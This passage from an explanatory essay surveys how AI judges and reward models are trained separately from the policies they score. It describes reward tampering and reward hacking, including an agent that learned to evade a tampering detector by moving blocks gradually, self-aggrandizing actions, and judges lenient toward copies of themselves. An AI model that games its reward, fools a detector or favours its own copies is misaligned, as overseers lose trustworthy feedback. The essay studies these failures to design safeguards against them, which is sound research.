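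A more serious doubt is whether the training carries over. A critic that learns to distrust tidy layout in mathematics may also distrust it in essays. But it could become accurate about algebra and still overrate flattery, because no program's result measures flattery. K2 relies on its rubrics to catch faults of that kind. They forbid opening a response with praise for the user or the question, and they forbid any sentence explaining why the response is good. A judge that applied the second rule would have had a reason to mark down Liu and colleagues' policy, which added favorable assessments to its refusals.

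The rubrics also penalize phrases such as "I might be wrong", and Moonshot acknowledges that K2 may therefore sound more certain than it should. K2 still ranked first among open models and fifth overall on a public leaderboard in July 2025, based on more than 3,000 blind votes. Those votes compared whole models, so they don't measure how much the critic's updates contributed.

DeepSeek-V4 goes further than K2 by using reinforcement learning to train its answering and judging together. Whether V4 meets the criterion depends on how DeepSeek rewards the judging. Kili Technology, a training-data supplier, writes that V4's judge reduces the need for human annotation but still requires evaluation data guided by rubrics. Human verdicts would give the judging role a separate signal, but a rubric alone wouldn't, because the model itself decides whether an answer satisfies it.

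### Judges trained on what happened

Developers can also train the judge on real outcomes and then stop updating it. In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this for agents that operate a computer. Suppose an agent must add notes to every slide of a presentation, so a single slide without notes means it failed. The last screenshot may not show whether every slide has notes, so the judge decides what to inspect, and a helper model opens the file and looks.

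The judge's training reward depended on whether its verdict matched a program's record of the outcome and whether it had used the helper for an inspection. Without an inspection, correct verdicts received a larger reward and wrong ones a larger penalty. The team then froze the judge and used its verdicts to train the agent. The judge and the agent had started from the same 4-billion-parameter model.

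This arrangement satisfies the criterion because the judge learned only from teachers' examples and recorded outcomes, and the agent's training couldn't change it. The judge agreed with the program 74.1 percent of the time on average across three benchmarks, compared with 69.6 percent for the same model without this training. Its rewards raised the agent's success rate by 3.2 percentage points, and by 5.4 points on multi-application tasks excluded from the agent's training. But the judge was still wrong about a quarter of the time, which leaves many errors for an agent to exploit.

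Good outcome data are often scarce. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) describes a critic for coding agents that learned from whether people accepted an agent's code into their project and how much of the code survived. Only 6 percent of the work had labels for acceptance and only 4 percent for survival, so the researchers also trained the critic to predict 24 rubric features, which were labeled for every piece of work.

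An agent can probably influence whether its code is accepted more easily than whether the code survives. It might get weak code accepted by describing it persuasively, but people may remove the code once it fails.

### Asking people when the scores diverge

Expert labels are expensive, so it makes sense to request them when they would help the judge most. *Scaling Verification for Self-Improvement in Embodied Reasoning* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) introduces VeriFine, which does this for models that drive cars or steer robots. The policy and judge have separate weights, so VeriFine tests the value of a separate signal without the added problem of weight sharing.

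The driving policy looks at a scene, explains what to do and predicts a path. A small judge model scores its explanations, and these scores are the reward. A fixed evaluator, which compares explanations with references that experts have checked, scores the policy on 2,134 other scenes every 150 training steps. The system watches for stalled progress on those scenes and for a gap between the two measures:

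$$G_t = \left|\Delta R^{\text{judge}}_t - \Delta P_t\right|$$

Here $\Delta R^{\text{judge}}_t$ is the latest change in the judge's average score and $\Delta P_t$ is the change in the fixed evaluator's. If the judge's average rises by 3 points while the fixed evaluator's rises by 0.4, the gap is 2.6, well above the threshold of 0.5. The system then selects cases where the judge seems uncertain or inconsistent, and human experts score them. A software agent proposes changes to the judge's rubric, and the team accepts a change only if it improves agreement with the experts on the new cases without a substantial loss on the old ones.

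This was necessary because the first version of the judge scored harder scenes very differently from humans. Its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with human scores on ordinary driving scenes, but only 0.07 on harder scenes collected after the policy had improved, such as a pedestrian stepping into the lane. Revising the judge raised the correlation on the harder scenes to 0.74.

The better judges also trained better policies. In one comparison, Zhou and colleagues picked the training scenes at random, started every policy from the same checkpoint and varied only the judge that supplied the reward:

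| Judge supplying the reward | Policy's score from the fixed evaluator (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No training | 60.6 |
| First version | 58.7 |
| Second version | 65.3 |
| Third version | 68.5 |

Training against the first judge made the policy slightly worse, while training against its successors improved it.

VeriFine's alarm depends on the fixed evaluator, which is a language model. The team trained it on about 500,000 examples scored by Claude, GPT and Gemini models, and the judge also learned from a Claude model. If both learned the same error from Claude, their scores could rise together without setting off the alarm. But the references give the evaluator some information of its own, and its scores correlated with human scores at 0.82.

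The judge can also affect its own training signal. When the judge and the experts disagree, the experts read the judge's explanations and may change their scores. This can correct human mistakes, but persuasive explanations could also lead the experts to adopt the judge's mistakes. To guard against this, the researchers had other people score a separate test set without seeing the judge's scores. The final judge's scores had a correlation of 0.82 with theirs.

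### Three harder cases

A model that has been told to improve its judge must be allowed some influence over it. Suppose the model rewrites the judge's rubric, and the share of its own answers that pass rises from 60 to 75 percent. If the judge's correct verdicts on 100 independently graded answers also rise from 80 to 88, that improvement justifies the change. If they fall to 74, the only thing in the new rubric's favor is that it gives higher scores.

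*Reward Engine* (2026) safeguards an evaluator by testing it on counterexamples before use, checking every repair against past cases, and then freezing it while it is in use. The quality of these tests depends on their cases, and a model that chose and labeled all of them could leave out those that expose its own weaknesses without falsifying anything.

*Think-with-Rubrics* warned that a model that writes its own rubric can make it easy to satisfy. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) uses a stricter rule. A model receives reports of successful and failed runs and writes criteria, each of which must describe something common in the successes and rare in the failures. "The answer is in English" would not qualify, because it is probably true of both. The model also gets a list of existing criteria that gave the same result on nearly every run, so it can sharpen them.

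A rubric built by comparing successful and failed runs provides a separate signal if something other than the model decides which runs succeeded. The rubric can still be a poor training target. If the successful runs happened to have longer reports, the rubric might include "the report is detailed" because it distinguishes them from the failures, and the policy could then learn to write long reports about failed work.

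Training a judge on its own verdicts is the most awkward of these cases. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from Baidu, trains a judge this way. The judge compares two given answers eight times, and each verdict counts as +1 for the second answer or −1 for the first. The procedure averages the eight verdicts, adds the average of the labels from earlier rounds, and uses the sign of the sum as the new label. Verdicts that match this label earn a reward, plus a small bonus if their written reasons resemble those of the other verdicts.

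For example, suppose five current verdicts favor the second answer (+1 each) and three favor the first (−1 each), for an average of 0.25. If the earlier labels were −1, −1 and +1, their average is about −0.33. The two averages add up to about −0.08, so the label goes to the first answer, and the five verdicts in the majority lose reward. Including past labels makes one noisy round less likely to reverse the label.

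The method made the judge more accurate as well as more consistent. The average score of an 8-billion-parameter judge on five benchmarks with known preferences rose from 70.9 to 73.5, compared with 72.5 after training on labeled preferences and 71.7 after training on plain majority votes.

Liang and colleagues' procedure is neither legitimate nor suspect by this criterion. The judge has no separate signal, since its labels come from its own verdicts. But training doesn't push it to score a policy higher, because the answers are given and one of them has to win each comparison. Benchmarks can show that this particular judge is accurate, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that the next one will be, since it might become more consistent about its mistakes. This assessment would change if the same weights also wrote the answers, because learning to write in a certain style could then shift the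 judge's verdicts, which would become its labels.

The separation can also be partial. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), a critic earns a reward when it points out a real weakness, the policy follows its advice, and the answer improves in that respect. This is reasonable, because correct advice doesn't help if the policy can't use it. But the policy's response then partly determines what the critic learns. If the policy readily fixes punctuation but doesn't act on objections to its argument, the reward favors comments about punctuation.

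### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

Developers can change which action the judge's feedback reinforces instead of training the judge separately. In an ordinary system, an agent that tampers receives the inflated feedback for the action that inflated it. Decoupled approval, which Uesato and colleagues proposed in 2020, removes this link by having the agent's policy produce two actions independently at each step. The agent carries out one and asks for feedback on the other, and training reinforces only the action it asked about.

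Suppose an agent can do its task, which deserves a feedback of 0.6, or tamper, which deserves 0.1 but adds 0.8 to whatever feedback arrives next. With ordinary feedback, the task earns 0.6 and tampering earns 0.9, so the agent learns to tamper. With decoupled feedback, there are four combinations:

| Action carried out | Feedback if the agent asks about the task | Feedback if it asks about tampering |
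|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Tampering | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Average, if both are equally likely | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Doing the task now scores 1.0 and tampering scores 0.5. Tampering still inflates the feedback, but equally for both questions, and the difference of 0.5 is the correct difference between the two actions' scores.

The general proof is short. Let $k$ be the action the agent asks about, $\delta(s,k)$ the feedback that action deserves in state $s$, and $c$ the amount that the action carried out adds. Because $c$ and $k$ are independent, the expected update is

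$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\cdot 0$$

The average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)$ is zero because probabilities must add up to one. Making one action more likely makes others less likely, so a bonus that is the same for every action cancels out.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in REALab, where an agent collects apples and can change its feedback by moving blocks. An agent with ordinary rewards tampered in 78 percent of episodes and collected almost no apples. An agent that learned from approval tampered in 18 percent of episodes without decoupling and 6 percent with it. An agent whose reward the blocks couldn't affect also tampered in 6 percent, so the remaining cases were probably accidents. The approval came from a network trained on the true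 rewards, which made it far better feedback than people could usually give.

They also tried penalizing an ordinary agent whenever a trained detector recognized tampering. That agent tampered in 84 percent of episodes and learned to get past the detector by moving the blocks a little at a time.

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to all feedback. Uesato and colleagues think this is too strong for many real settings, and they name the exception "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise the feedback only for questions about themselves. Suppose tampering adds its 0.8 only when the agent asks about tampering. Asking about the task then always earns 0.6. If the agent carries out tampering with probability $p$, asking about tampering earns an average of

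$$0.1 + 0.8\,p$$

This exceeds 0.6 when $p$ is above 0.625. An agent that rarely tampers learns to tamper even less, while one that tampers most of the time learns to always tamper. Uesato and colleagues similarly suspected that their guarantee might hold if self-aggrandizing actions were rare enough.

Shared weights can produce this kind of inflation. In the earlier single-weight example, the judge's score rose only for the confident answer, which training had reinforced.

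Decoupling also has a more basic problem when the judge shares weights with the model being trained. It assumes that tampering comes from the action the model carries out, so it trains the model on feedback about a different action. But with shared weights, that training itself changes the judge, whichever action the model carries out.

Decoupling may be more useful when the policy and judge share a context. If the policy writes a remark that makes the judge generous toward every answer, developers could have the judge read that remark and then score an independently written answer. The remark would raise all scores equally, so the policy would gain no advantage from writing it. A remark that praised one particular answer would still break the assumption that all scores rise equally.

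### What a written norm adds

Models also judge copies of themselves where nobody has built a separate signal, for example when one instance reviews another's code. Developers can still tell models how to behave in that role. In Claude's constitution, which describes the conduct Anthropic wants from its models, the company asks Claude to evaluate other models, including its own copies and successors, without special leniency.

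A written norm that scores shouldn't depend on whether the judge is related to the model that wrote the answer makes tampering easier to define. Everitt and colleagues' definition depends on the conditions that designers rely on, and the norm states one of those conditions in advance. A policy that learns to mark its answers so that a copy of itself recognizes and favors them has then broken a written condition.

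A separate signal rewards accurate verdicts only on the cases it covers. A model that understood its situation could judge those cases accurately and still be lenient toward its copies in other cases. A norm of impartial judging may also help here, because if training had given the model a real commitment to that norm, the commitment could apply to new cases too.

But the judge has to apply the norm against leniency with the same weights that produce its verdicts, and it can follow the norm sincerely and still be wrong. Chen and Pan's judge lost accuracy without favoring anyone, and a judge that misses an addition error will miss it no matter who made it. The norm could even make a judge too harsh toward its copies. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 seemed too harsh toward their own poor summaries once Roytburg and colleagues had corrected for quality.

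Developers can test whether a model follows the norm by giving it independently graded work, telling it in half the trials that a copy of itself wrote the work and in the other half that a stranger did, and comparing the scores. To catch favoritism that comes from recognizing a familiar style, they also need Roytburg and colleagues' comparison with other models' work.
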